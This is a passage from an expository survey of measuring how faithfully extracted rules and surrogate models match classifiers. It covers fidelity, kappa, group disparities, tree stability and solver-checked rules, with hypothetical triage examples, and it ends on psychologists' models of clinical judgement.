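A second rule set flags 50 patients, 40 of whom the classifier also flags. The two disagree on 20 patients, ten in each direction, so fidelity is 98%. Chance agreement is now 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.79. Fidelity has risen by only three points, while kappa has gone from nothing to a respectable figure. Two further rule sets show what both measures leave out:

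| Patients the rules flag | Shared with the classifier's 50 | Extra flags | Fidelity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 98% | 0.79 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 98% | 0.74 |
| 70 | 50 | 20 | 98% | 0.82 |

The last three rule sets have the same fidelity and similar kappas, but they would mislead an auditor in different ways. The rules that flag 30 patients leave out two in five of the classifier's flags. The rules that flag 70 include all of them and add 20 others. Only the counts show this difference, so some researchers calculate fidelity separately for each class when one class is rare, as *Unifying VXAI* notes. The four rule sets agree with the classifier on 0%, 80%, 60% and 100% of the patients it flags.

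Kappa also depends on how common each class is, a standing criticism that *Limits to classification performance by relating Kullback-Leibler divergence to Cohen's Kappa* (2024) mentions. The 20 disagreements above give a kappa of 0.79, but if the classifier and the rules had each flagged 500 patients, 20 disagreements would have given 0.96. The verbal labels often attached to ranges of kappa help little in interpreting it. A kappa of 0.79 is customarily labeled "substantial" agreement, but *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) describes the ranges as somewhat arbitrary and cites a stricter reading, in which anything below 0.60 means significant disagreement.

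Percent agreement and kappa can rank the same results in opposite orders. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automated judges of whether a language model's written reasoning was faithful. The judges agreed in 82.3% of cases on one type of test, with a kappa of 0.35, and in 80.8% on another, with a higher kappa of 0.42.

### Single rules and scores

A specialist usually reviews rules one at a time and needs figures for each. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, define two. If $D$ is the set of all cases and $D_r$ the cases that meet the conditions of rule $r$, then

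$$\text{precision}(r) = \frac{\left|\{x \in D_r : M(x) = r(x)\}\right|}{|D_r|}, \qquad \text{coverage}(r) = \frac{|D_r|}{|D|}.$$

They call the first quantity the rule's fidelity. It is the same idea as an anchor's precision, but they calculate it on real cases instead of generated ones.

In the screening example, a rule might apply to 12 patients, all of whom the classifier flags. Its precision is 100% and its coverage 1.2%, and it accounts for 12 of the 50 flags. The rule "flag nobody" is useless, but its figures look better, with a precision of 95% and a coverage of 100%. A reader also can't calculate the fidelity of a whole list from the figures for each rule, because rules may overlap and some cases may meet no rule. If a list covers 700 of 1,000 patients and matches the model on 686 of them, its fidelity is 98% of the patients it covers but 68.6% of all patients. Adding a default answer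 for the other 300 would produce another figure.

Many classifiers first produce a score, such as a probability of 0.51, and then assign a class according to whether the score passes a threshold. When the surrogate produces scores too, analysts often use R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, writes it for a model $f$ and a surrogate $g$ as

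$$R^2(f,g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{\text{Var}(f(x))}.$$

R² is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a surrogate that always gives the model's average score, and negative for a worse one. It does not depend on the classification threshold, so it can be misleading for a classifier. Suppose a model gives 500 patients a score of 0.1, 400 a score of 0.9 and 100 a score of 0.51, and flags everyone above 0.5. A surrogate that matches these scores except for giving the last hundred 0.49 has an R² above 0.999, but it puts one patient in ten in a different class from the model. Conversely, if a model gives half its patients 0.45 and half 0.55, a surrogate that gives them 0 and 1 respectively matches every class but has an R² of −80.

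### How accuracy limits fidelity

With two classes, fidelity and accuracy are tied together by simple arithmetic. Let $a$ be the share of cases that the rules get right and the model gets wrong, and $b$ the share that the model gets right and the rules get wrong. Whenever the two disagree, one of them must match the label, because there are only two possible answers. So $a + b$ is the whole share of disagreements, 1 − fidelity. Cases on which they agree add equally to both accuracies, so the accuracies differ by $a - b$, and

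$$|\text{accuracy}_R - \text{accuracy}_M| = |a - b| \le a + b = 1 - \text{fidelity}.$$

If a model is 90% accurate and the rules have 98% fidelity, the rules' accuracy must lie between 88% and 92%. (The limit also holds with more classes. Both answers can then be wrong in different ways, which only makes $a + b$ smaller.)

High accuracy is a much weaker guide to fidelity. Suppose the model and the rules are each 90% accurate on 1,000 patients, so each makes 100 errors. Fidelity is 100% if the errors fall on the same patients, but 80% if they fall on entirely different patients. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) derives, for language models and their compressed versions, that the share of questions both answer correctly can be as low as the sum of their accuracies minus one. In a two-class task, fidelity can therefore be as low as $|\text{accuracy}_R + \text{accuracy}_M - 1|$. When expert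 labels are inconsistent, a model and its rules may each reach only 75% accuracy, and they could then disagree on half of all cases.

In *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023) report fidelity separately from "performance degradation", which is the gap between the model's accuracy and the rules' accuracy, divided by their average. In the example where the model and the rules make errors on different cases, degradation is zero and fidelity is 80%.

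An auditor will mostly care about the model's errors, and extracted rules can fail to reproduce many of them. For TREPAN's tree on the DNA promoter task, the published accuracies and fidelity imply that the tree repeated only about 40% of the network's errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines a suitable measure, kappa calculated on whether each answer is right or wrong instead of on the answers themselves. The promoter tree would score about 0.27. This version of kappa cannot be high when the accuracies are far apart. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) starts from the inequality above and shows that a difference of $d$ between the accuracies limits it to $(1-d)^2/(1+d^2)$, which is 0.62 for a difference of 20 points. Only classifiers with accuracies of 60% and 40% can reach that figure. With accuracies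 of 95% and 75%, chance agreement is 72.5% and actual agreement can be at most 80%, so the limit is about 0.27.

A surrogate can also match a model more closely than it matches the data when the outputs are amounts of money. Eshbaugh trained a network on recorded medical insurance costs, which are outcome labels, and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but 0.67 against the actual costs. The network itself reached 0.87 on the actual costs, and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to them reached 0.78. The surrogate therefore reproduced most of the variation in the network's predictions but little of what made the network more accurate than the ordinary linear model.

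### Which cases go into the score

Fidelity depends on the cases used to measure it. Suppose the triage network's slipped-clip fault makes it answer "can wait" for every saturation below 70%, where the three-question tree answers "urgent". With six such readings among the 1,000 test patients, the fault lowers the tree's fidelity by only 0.6 points, to 95.6%. If the analyst generates patients with saturations spread evenly from 50% to 100%, two in five will be below 70%, and the tree's fidelity cannot exceed 60%. If all the generated patients have saturations below 70%, it is zero. The first figure estimates how often the tree and the network will differ on ordinary arrivals, and the last shows that someone reading only the tree would miss the network's fault on a rare and dangerous group of cases.

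Published scores vary in the same way. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures error on 50,000 generated cases around the one it explains, while *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² on altered copies of a test case. The size of the neighbourhood also matters a good deal. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted linear surrogates to a network on a toy problem with two inputs, using regions of different sizes around one case. Agreement generally fell as the region grew. The weight on one input also changed sign, so the explanation itself depended on the size of the region.

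Fidelity can be similarly uneven on real data. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict recorded Californian house values, using only areas in the middle 80% by income. A linear surrogate matched the network with an R² of about 0.65 in that range and in the richest tenth, but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. In the richest tenth, the surrogate predicted the recorded values better than the network did, although its fidelity was about the same as in the middle range.

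Agreement estimates are less certain when they are based on few cases. In the screening example, 98% fidelity on 1,000 patients has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 97% to 99%. The 80% agreement on the classifier's flags is based on only 50 patients, so its interval is wider, from 67% to 89%. Kappa also needs a confidence interval, and *Beyond accuracy* (2020) points out that many papers calculate this interval wrongly.

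For some models, an analyst can avoid sampling. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to turn any ensemble of decision trees into a single tree that gives the same answer for every possible input, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) recounts. The method finds the smallest such tree, which may still be far too big to read. Checking whether an existing tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But comparing two single trees is easy because a program can go through their leaves.

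### Fidelity for different groups of people

An average can also hide poor fidelity for some of the people the model classifies. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this on four datasets whose labels are recorded facts or outcomes, not expert judgements. On each dataset they trained a neural network and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability). They then fitted four kinds of surrogate on separate cases and measured fidelity on a held-out tenth of the data, repeating the procedure five times. Two surrogates, LIME and SHAP, explain one prediction at a time with a linear model. The other two, a small decision tree and a sum of curves with one curve per input, describe the whole model.

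Their main measure is the largest shortfall of any group from the average:

$$\Delta = \max_j \left(\text{fidelity}_{\text{all}} - \text{fidelity}_{\text{group } j}\right).$$

For LIME this ranged from 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points across the datasets and models, although overall fidelity was above 85% throughout. For the two whole-model surrogates it ranged from 0 to 13.5 points. SHAP showed no gaps when it used every input, because it then reproduces the model exactly, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited the number of inputs. The results for the neural networks were:

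| What the network predicts | Groups compared | Largest shortfall, LIME | Largest shortfall, tree | Gap between groups in AUROC, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (5 groups) | 21.4 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Reoffending | Race (2 groups) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

AUROC is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random case from the model's positive class than to one from its negative class. When positive answers are rare, AUROC can show a gap that doesn't appear in fidelity, the plain rate of agreement. For the logistic regression that predicted deaths in intensive care, the surrogate tree's fidelity differed between men and women by 1.2 points, but its AUROC differed by 8.1.

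These gaps matter most when an auditor uses the rules to look for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the rules misstate the difference in flag rates between two groups by exactly the difference in the rules' average errors on those groups. Suppose a model flags 10% of women and 6% of men, while the rules flag 7% of women and 6% of men. If the rules differ from the model only by missing some of the women it flags, their fidelity is 97% for women and 100% for men. Both scores would pass as excellent in almost any report, even though the rules reduce the four-point difference in flag rates to one point.

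Giving each group equal weight when fitting the surrogate did not reliably close the gaps for trees. For the neural networks, LIME's gaps narrowed on three of the four datasets with a method that puts extra weight on the cases LIME first got wrong. Making the underlying model fairer had mixed results. On the bar exam data, the tree's average fidelity gap between racial groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its AUROC gap was 7.0 points, no better than before. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

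*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) later looked for the causes. The study simulated 20,000 cases so that one property of the data could be changed at a time, and explained the models with LIME. A group's share of the training data mattered little, producing gaps of at most 1.6 points. Gaps reached about 4.5 points when the training data lacked part of one group's range of values. When the inputs had a different relationship to the outcome in each group, gaps in the most extreme setting reached 27.6 points for a neural network but stayed below one point for logistic regression. On real income data, the gaps were between 4.6 and 7.8 points even with equal numbers of men and women in training. If these causes are typical, collecting data on more patients from a poorly served group will not be enough when the model uses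 a different pattern for that group, because a short list of rules may not have room for it.

Other types of explanation seem to have a similar problem. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) attributes part of it to people with rare combinations of features, for whom a simple approximation has little data to follow. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines explanations written by language models and traces differences in faithfulness to errors triggered by certain input values, which are more common in some groups than in others. Group membership itself does not trigger the errors.

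### Trading fidelity against length and coverage

An analyst can nearly always raise fidelity by adding rules or conditions. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the choice of a surrogate as a balance between matching the model and staying simple, with a weight $\lambda$ on simplicity. For a decision tree, one version is to minimise

$$(1 - \text{fidelity}) + \lambda \times \text{number of questions}.$$

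The triage tree had 88.4% fidelity with one question and 95.6% with three. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, each question must add one percentage point of fidelity to justify its inclusion. The totals are then 0.126 for one question and 0.074 for three, so the longer tree is better. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the totals are 0.166 and 0.194, and the analyst would keep only the oxygen question. A fourth question that identified the six patients with slipped clips would add 0.6 points of fidelity, too little to justify including it even when $\lambda$ is 0.01.

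The other way to increase fidelity without lengthening the rules is to describe fewer cases. Poyiadzi and colleagues show that when a surrogate has to match the model over a smaller region, a simpler surrogate does as well as a complicated one did over the original region, though it explains less of the model.

Yuan and colleagues measured the trade-off between precision and coverage on ten public datasets. Their program fits a forest of trees to a model's answers, keeps the paths that meet the user's minimum precision, minimum coverage and maximum length, and picks a small set of rules that covers as many cases as possible. They raised the minimum precision from 70% to 90% in steps of five points. Coverage fell markedly on all ten datasets as the minimum approached 90%. On datasets with several classes, the list of rules also became shorter because few rules could meet the minimum. A short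 list of very precise rules may therefore look successful only because it leaves out the difficult cases. They calculated these figures on the same cases they had used to build the rules, so results on new cases would probably be somewhat worse.

The length of a rule set depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. With a minimum precision of 85%, Yuan and colleagues' rule sets covered nearly all cases in most of the two-class datasets using only two conditions per rule. A single decision tree needed fewer but longer rules to cover as much. Shorter rules may suit human readers better, even if there are more of them. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023) note in *DeforestVis* that people using Yuan and colleagues' system seldom examined more than two conditions at once. Their tool uses trees with one condition each and lets the user add trees until fidelity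 is high enough. The trees' votes have different weights, however, so the reader still has to add them up, as with RuleFit. Some surrogates, such as those of stroke models with 128 terms, are far too long to add up mentally.

### What a fidelity report should state

A specialist needs more than a single percentage to judge a set of rules. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting which region a surrogate describes, what share of test cases it fits acceptably, and where it is unreliable. Balagopalan and colleagues add that analysts should report fidelity separately for each group and choose the measure carefully, because rare classes affect some measures more than others.

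For the second rule set in the screening example, the report should first say where the 1,000 patients came from and confirm that the analyst did not use them to build the rules. It should then give the four counts: 40 patients flagged by both the classifier and the rules, 10 by the classifier alone, 10 by the rules alone, and 940 by neither. Readers can calculate fidelity, kappa and the agreement within each class from these counts, but the analyst should supply the confidence intervals. The report should also give the number of rules and conditions, each rule's precision and coverage, the number of patients who met no rule, and the answer the rule set gave when two rules conflicted. Results for generated patients with rare or dangerous readings should be in a separate table, as should results for each patient group, with the group's size. The report should also list the 20 patients on whom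 the rules and the classifier disagree, since a specialist can review that many individually.

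## Do rules that match the model's answers also give its reasons?

Rules can match a model's answers on every recorded case and still rely on an input that the model does not use. Suppose the imaginary hospital trains a second network on the nurses' decisions, with two yes-or-no inputs: whether the patient reports chest pain, and whether the record contains an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). Staff take an ECG from everyone with chest pain and from nobody else, so each of 1,000 test patients has either both (150 patients) or neither (850). The network has learned to output "urgent" whenever there is an ECG, and chest pain has no effect on its output. Because the two columns are identical, a tree-fitting program uses whichever comes first in the spreadsheet. Here that is chest pain, so the extracted rule is "if chest pain, then urgent".

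The rule has 100% fidelity, and any cardiologist would approve it. Then the ECG machine breaks down, and a man arrives with crushing chest pain. Without an ECG, the network classifies him as "can wait", but under the rule he is urgent.

More records of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake, because every patient in them would have both findings or neither. TREPAN can expose it by inventing patients, because it draws each input separately. It would give 15% of them chest pain and, independently, 15% an ECG, so 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% would have only one of the two. The rule and the network disagree on all of these patients, so fidelity falls to 74.5%. Even if 20 of the 1,000 real patients had only one of the two findings, the wrong rule would still have 98% fidelity on the real records.

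Researchers can also intervene inside the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines large networks built to classify the rows of tables, and accepts a rule as a faithful surrogate only if it passes four tests. Three compare the rule's output with the model's. In the fourth, the researchers alter the network's internals, for example by making its attention weights uniform in all but one layer. This test excludes rules that match the unaltered network but depend on mechanisms they don't include. An outside auditor who can only submit cases cannot run such a test.

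### Many trees for one model

Different trees can also fit the same answers about equally well. A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) notes that trees of similar accuracy may classify some inputs differently, while many others divide the cases identically and differ only in how they are written. For instance, the hospital's triage tree could test heart rate first and oxygen last without changing any patient's class.

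Listing every good tree used to take a great deal of time and memory. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that usually finds almost all of them with a small fraction of both. The program works on labelled cases, but an auditor could replace the labels with the model's answers and check whether an input that appears in one tree appears in all of them.

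Most fitting programs return a single tree, and which tree they return may depend on chance differences in the sample. Early questions decide which cases reach the later ones, so when two questions near the top are almost equally good, the choice between them can change everything below. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured this on eight datasets. For each dataset, they trained one random forest and fitted 100 surrogate trees to it, each using a new set of generated cases nine times the size of the forest's training set. One dataset has expert labels, clinicians' diagnoses of depression in 836 people who had answered 88 questions.

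On five of the eight datasets, including the depression data, all 100 trees were different. Even the most stable dataset gave 70 different trees. Yet the trees matched their forests' answers about 80% of the time, at least as often as the more stable trees that the researchers built later, so measuring fidelity would not have revealed the problem. However, two trees counted as different if a single question or cut-off differed, and the trees had up to 31 questions, so many of them were probably similar.

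The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose is to generate more cases wherever the choice of question is close. At each split, their program estimates the probability $p$ that a fresh sample would favour another question. If $p$ is above a tolerance $\alpha$, the program increases the sample from $n$ to about

$$n' = n \left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2,$$

where $Z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$. With a tolerance of 10% and an estimated $p$ of 30%, this is $(1.28/0.52)^2$, or about six times as many cases. The researchers allowed up to 500,000 per split. The depression forest then gave only six different trees, and one of them appeared 86 times in 100. It asks at most five questions and matches the forest about 90% of the time. A dataset about cars still produced 41 different trees, the commonest appearing 13 times.

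These larger samples address only the randomness in fitting the tree. A forest trained on different patients might lead to a different tree, which Zhou and colleagues leave for later research. They also fitted a tree to a forest trained on COMPAS records, with reoffending as an outcome label. One of the tree's 15 questions, reached by 918 of 7,214 defendants, is whether the defendant is African American. An auditor looking for racial bias would want to know how often that question reappears when the tree is refitted.

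Such checks seem to be rare. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) cites several earlier studies that fitted trees to black boxes and notes that none considered whether the trees were stable. Fidelity is also no substitute for a stability test. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) refitted linear surrogates on 50 resampled versions of each dataset. Fidelity was moderate on both the California housing data and the aircraft wing noise data, but the surrogate's weights were stable on the wing data and varied more on the housing data than on any other dataset.

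Where several surrogates fit, someone can also choose one that makes the model look better than it is.

### Proving a rule

A stricter standard does away with samples. A rule is proved when every possible input that meets its conditions gets the stated class. For a model $M$, conditions $\varphi$ and class $c$,

$$\forall x:\ \varphi(x) \Rightarrow M(x) = c.$$

The chest-pain rule fails immediately, because a patient with chest pain and no ECG is a possible input.

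An auditor can check less obvious rules with a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or shows that none exist. The auditor enters the rule's conditions, a complete description of the model, and the requirement that the model's answer differ from the rule's. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exist, it has proved that the rule matches the model's answer whenever the rule's conditions hold.

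Take a model with three inputs, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: low oxygen ($L$), fast pulse ($F$), and age 65 or over ($A$). It classifies a patient as urgent when

$$3L + 2F + 2A > 2.5.$$

This model gives the same answers as the four-rule triage tree. To check the rule "if fast pulse and 65 or over, then urgent", the solver sets $F$ and $A$ to 1 and searches for a value of $L$ that makes $3L + 4$ at most 2.5. No such value exists, which proves the rule. For the shorter rule "if fast pulse, then urgent", the solver sets only $F$ to 1 and searches for values of $L$ and $A$ that make $3L + 2 + 2A$ at most 2.5. It finds $L = 0$ and $A = 0$, so a 40-year-old with a fast pulse and normal oxygen is a counterexample.

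The same check can explain a single answer. An abductive explanation is a set of the case's own input values that guarantees the model's answer and from which no value can be removed without losing the guarantee. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, describes it as an answer to the question of why the model made its prediction. The usual algorithm fixes all the values, then tries to release each in turn and asks the solver whether the answer could now change. For a 70-year-old with a fast pulse and normal oxygen, it goes as follows:

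| Value released | Values still fixed | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 0$ | $F = 1$, $A = 1$ | None | Leave it out |
| $F = 1$ | $A = 1$ | $L = 0$, $F = 0$ (score 2) | Put it back |
| $A = 1$ | $F = 1$ | $L = 0$, $A = 0$ (score 2) | Put it back |

The explanation is that the patient has a fast pulse and is 65 or over. Like the earlier anchor, it omits normal oxygen, an unnecessary condition in the triage tree's path. Marques-Silva finds the same redundancy in a small published tree with five inputs. Six of its eight paths contain unnecessary conditions, and one path tests all five inputs when two would be enough. A rule in an ordered list, by contrast, may list too few conditions to guarantee the answer by themselves, because it applies only when no earlier rule does.

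One case may have several abductive explanations. If the 70-year-old also had low oxygen, "low oxygen" would be one, and "fast pulse and 65 or over" would be another. The algorithm returns the second if it tries to release oxygen first, and the first if it leaves oxygen until last. Both are true, so proving them doesn't determine which one the specialist should read. A contrastive explanation instead lists values that would have to change for the model to give another answer. For this patient, changing oxygen and pulse would be enough, as would changing oxygen and age.

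Proofs of this kind still depend only on which answer the model gives to each input. Two networks that give the same answer to every input have the same abductive explanations, even if they compute those answers by different internal steps. Those differences hardly matter to an auditor who wants to know which patients the model will misclassify, but they matter more to someone who intends to modify the network.

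### How often anchors fail the check

An anchor, which is a rule for a single case, needs to preserve the model's answer in only 95% of the generated cases that fit the rule. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used a solver to check such rules for boosted trees, ensembles in which each tree adds to the score of one class.

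In their introductory example, a model sorts animals into seven classes using seven trees with one test each. For a pit viper, the Anchors program returned "if no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, then reptile". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. None of the trees tests for hair or teeth, so half the rule's conditions concern inputs the model never uses. The rule the solver proved has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

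Ignatiev and colleagues ran their main test on five public datasets, using larger models with 50 trees per class. Most of the labels are recorded facts or outcomes, such as a person's income or whether a loan went bad.

| Dataset | Cases | Anchors with a counterexample | Average conditions in an anchor | Average conditions in a proved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5,579 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
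| Loans | 4,414 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending after prison | 3,696 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

An anchor fails this test if it has a single counterexample anywhere, so the last row does not mean that the rules are usually wrong. An anchor that holds for 98% of generated cases would meet its own standard but fail this test. The exceptions still matter, because they may include faults like the slipped finger clip. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a related point. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with less than perfect precision is uninformative about it, because a deep tree can have any number of tiny leaves. Imperfect anchors become informative once depth is limited.

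The check itself was cheap, averaging between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds per case, but it requires the model's full description.

### The difficulty of checking neural networks

Many modern networks are built from ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* proves that deciding whether a rule holds for such a network is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can always show quickly that none exists. The proof covers ordinary if-then rules, m-of-n rules, and rules whose conditions compare weighted sums of inputs.

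The check is hard because each unit can be on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network reduces to a weighted sum and the check is easy. But a network with two hidden layers of 50 units each has $2^{100}$ possible on-off patterns, or about $10^{30}$. A good solver can rule out huge numbers of patterns at once, but there is no guarantee that it will do so for a given network.

Checking a rule set as a whole is at least as hard. The same study proves that deciding whether a set is consistent (some network could obey it) is co-NP-hard, and so is deciding whether it is exhaustive (it leaves no choice of output). (Rules that say only that an output rises or falls with certain inputs are an exception. A network with a constant output obeys all of them, so they are always consistent and never exhaustive.)

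Even with unlimited computing, a finite set of if-then or m-of-n rules can be both consistent and exhaustive only if the ReLU network it describes has a constant output. Any other network has a small region where the output slopes, and one can shift the output slightly there without breaking a rule. This limit applies to the network's numerical output, so a long enough list of rules could still determine the class of every input.

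### What solvers can handle now

Solvers work well on models made of trees. Marques-Silva lists single trees, rule lists, random forests and boosted trees among the models for which practical methods exist, and names neural networks as a remaining problem. Solvers can also handle small neural networks if their design is simple. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) computed explanations for binarised networks, which are simplified networks whose weights and signals take only two values. These explanations hold over all possible inputs. The largest network had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 24 units.

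For ordinary networks, researchers usually prove only that the answer stays the same when inputs change slightly around one case. Even this becomes slow as networks grow. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) timed two programs on networks that classify handwritten digits, and both took longer on networks with more layers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) saves time by first proving an explanation for a smaller, simplified network, built so that the proof also holds for the original.

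*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate bounds to release many pixels at once. The program calculates the worst combined effect that a group of pixels could have, and releases the whole group if this cannot change the answer. Checking each pixel separately would be unsafe, because two pixels may each be irrelevant alone but change the answer together. The bounds are cautious, so the program may keep some pixels it could have released. An exact solver can then release more of them.

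On a laptop-class processor, the full procedure averaged 9 to 138 seconds per image for four networks that read digits or traffic signs. The researchers also produced explanations for a deeper network that recognises objects in small colour photographs. These models are small by current standards, and Stan and colleagues list scaling formal reasoning to today's large general-purpose models as an open problem.

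The resulting explanations are correct but almost impossible to read. They averaged 114 pixels for the better of the two digit networks and more than 320 for both traffic-sign networks. A typical one amounts to "if these 322 pixels keep exactly these values, and no other pixel changes by more than 0.01, the answer stays the same." A specialist could view the pixels as a picture, but could not dispute that statement the way they could dispute a three-condition rule.

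### Proofs about impossible people

Proved rules may also be long because the solver checks inputs that could never occur. For the income data, these include husbands who have never married. An explanation may then need to state both that a man is a husband and that he is married, although the first implies the second.

Yu and colleagues add background knowledge to the solver's constraints. Their program searches the training data for relationships without exceptions, such as "if husband, then married", and makes the solver ignore any input that breaks them. On average, these relationships held more than 99% of the time on held-out data. The average length of the shortest explanations fell from 7.46 conditions to 3.65 for a rule list trained on the income data, and from 7.51 to 3.00 for a binarised network. Background knowledge can also make an anchor valid if its only counterexamples were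 people who could not exist. Marques-Silva accepts that anchors fail less often when background knowledge is included, but still doubts that they deserve trust.

One of Yu and colleagues' examples shows a drawback of the shorter explanations. A model answers 1 when at least two of its three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, are 1. For the case $a = 1$, $b = 1$, $c = 0$, the only abductive explanation is that $a$ and $b$ are both 1. If we add the background knowledge that $a$ and $b$ are both 1 whenever $c$ is 0, then "$c = 0$" becomes a valid explanation by itself, even though a 0 can only count against an answer of 1.

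The chest-pain rule would be accepted in the same way. A program searching the hospital's 1,000 records would find that chest pain and an ECG always occur together. Given this as background knowledge, the solver would ignore patients who have one without the other, and "if chest pain, then urgent" would count as proved even for a network that doesn't use chest pain. Yu and colleagues' program offers a partial safeguard because it can list the background rules an explanation depends on. A nurse who read "every patient with chest pain has an ECG" on that list could point out that the ECG machine sometimes breaks down.

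## Do the rules describe how the experts themselves decide?

A classifier trained on an expert's labels is a model of that expert, but the rules extracted from it may not describe the expert's own reasoning. Psychologists faced the same problem when they began fitting formulas to clinicians' judgements, long before anyone extracted rules from a network.

### Models of judges

In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) fitted weighted sums to judges' ratings. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. The best weighted sum correlated 0.948 with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. When the judge rated the same people again several days later, the two sets of ratings correlated only 0.876, so almost all of what the formula missed was the judge's own inconsistency.

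Hoffman nevertheless argued that even a formula that matched a judge's ratings perfectly would not reveal the judge's mental process. Suppose the ratings always equal $X + Y$, for two positive inputs. They also equal $\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$, which is the same number, so nobody could tell from the ratings which calculation the judge performed, or whether the judge performed either. Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic", a word from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so the chemical formula is correct for both but does not describe the structure of either.

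He also asked judges to divide 100 points among the inputs according to how much each one mattered to them. He compared the points with a relative weight for each input,

$$w_i = \frac{\beta_i r_i}{R^2},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the input's coefficient in the weighted sum, $r_i$ its correlation with the ratings, and $R$ the correlation between the whole sum and the ratings. Coefficients alone can mislead. In Hoffman's example, one input correlates 0.4 with the ratings, and another has no correlation with them but correlates 0.707 with the first. The coefficients are 0.8 and −0.566, and the second would be −0.566 even if the judge had never seen that input. The relative weights are 1 and 0. The intelligence judge's points differed noticeably from the relative weights on three of the nine inputs, although the formula predicted this judge's ratings almost perfectly. A second judge, whose ratings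 were harder to predict, described the weights better.

In another experiment, a psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and said he looked for patterns. For instance, two of the scores mattered to him only when both were very high or very low. Hoffman built a model that included these patterns, and its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum of the eight scores. Hoffman remarked that perhaps people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but he cautioned that this was a sample of one.

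A weighted sum that fits a judge's answers well does not show that the judge was adding things up, either. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) recounts an experiment in which people learned a rule designed to depend on combinations of size, shape and colour. After training, one person's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct ones. A weighted sum fitted to that person's answers reached 0.89.

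In his own study, Goldberg tested whether such formulas are generally more accurate than the people they imitate. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. A hospital or clinic had already diagnosed each patient with either psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, which served as expert labels, and used the diagnoses only to test the results. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

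An equation splits the difference into its parts:

$$r_{\text{person}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e.$$

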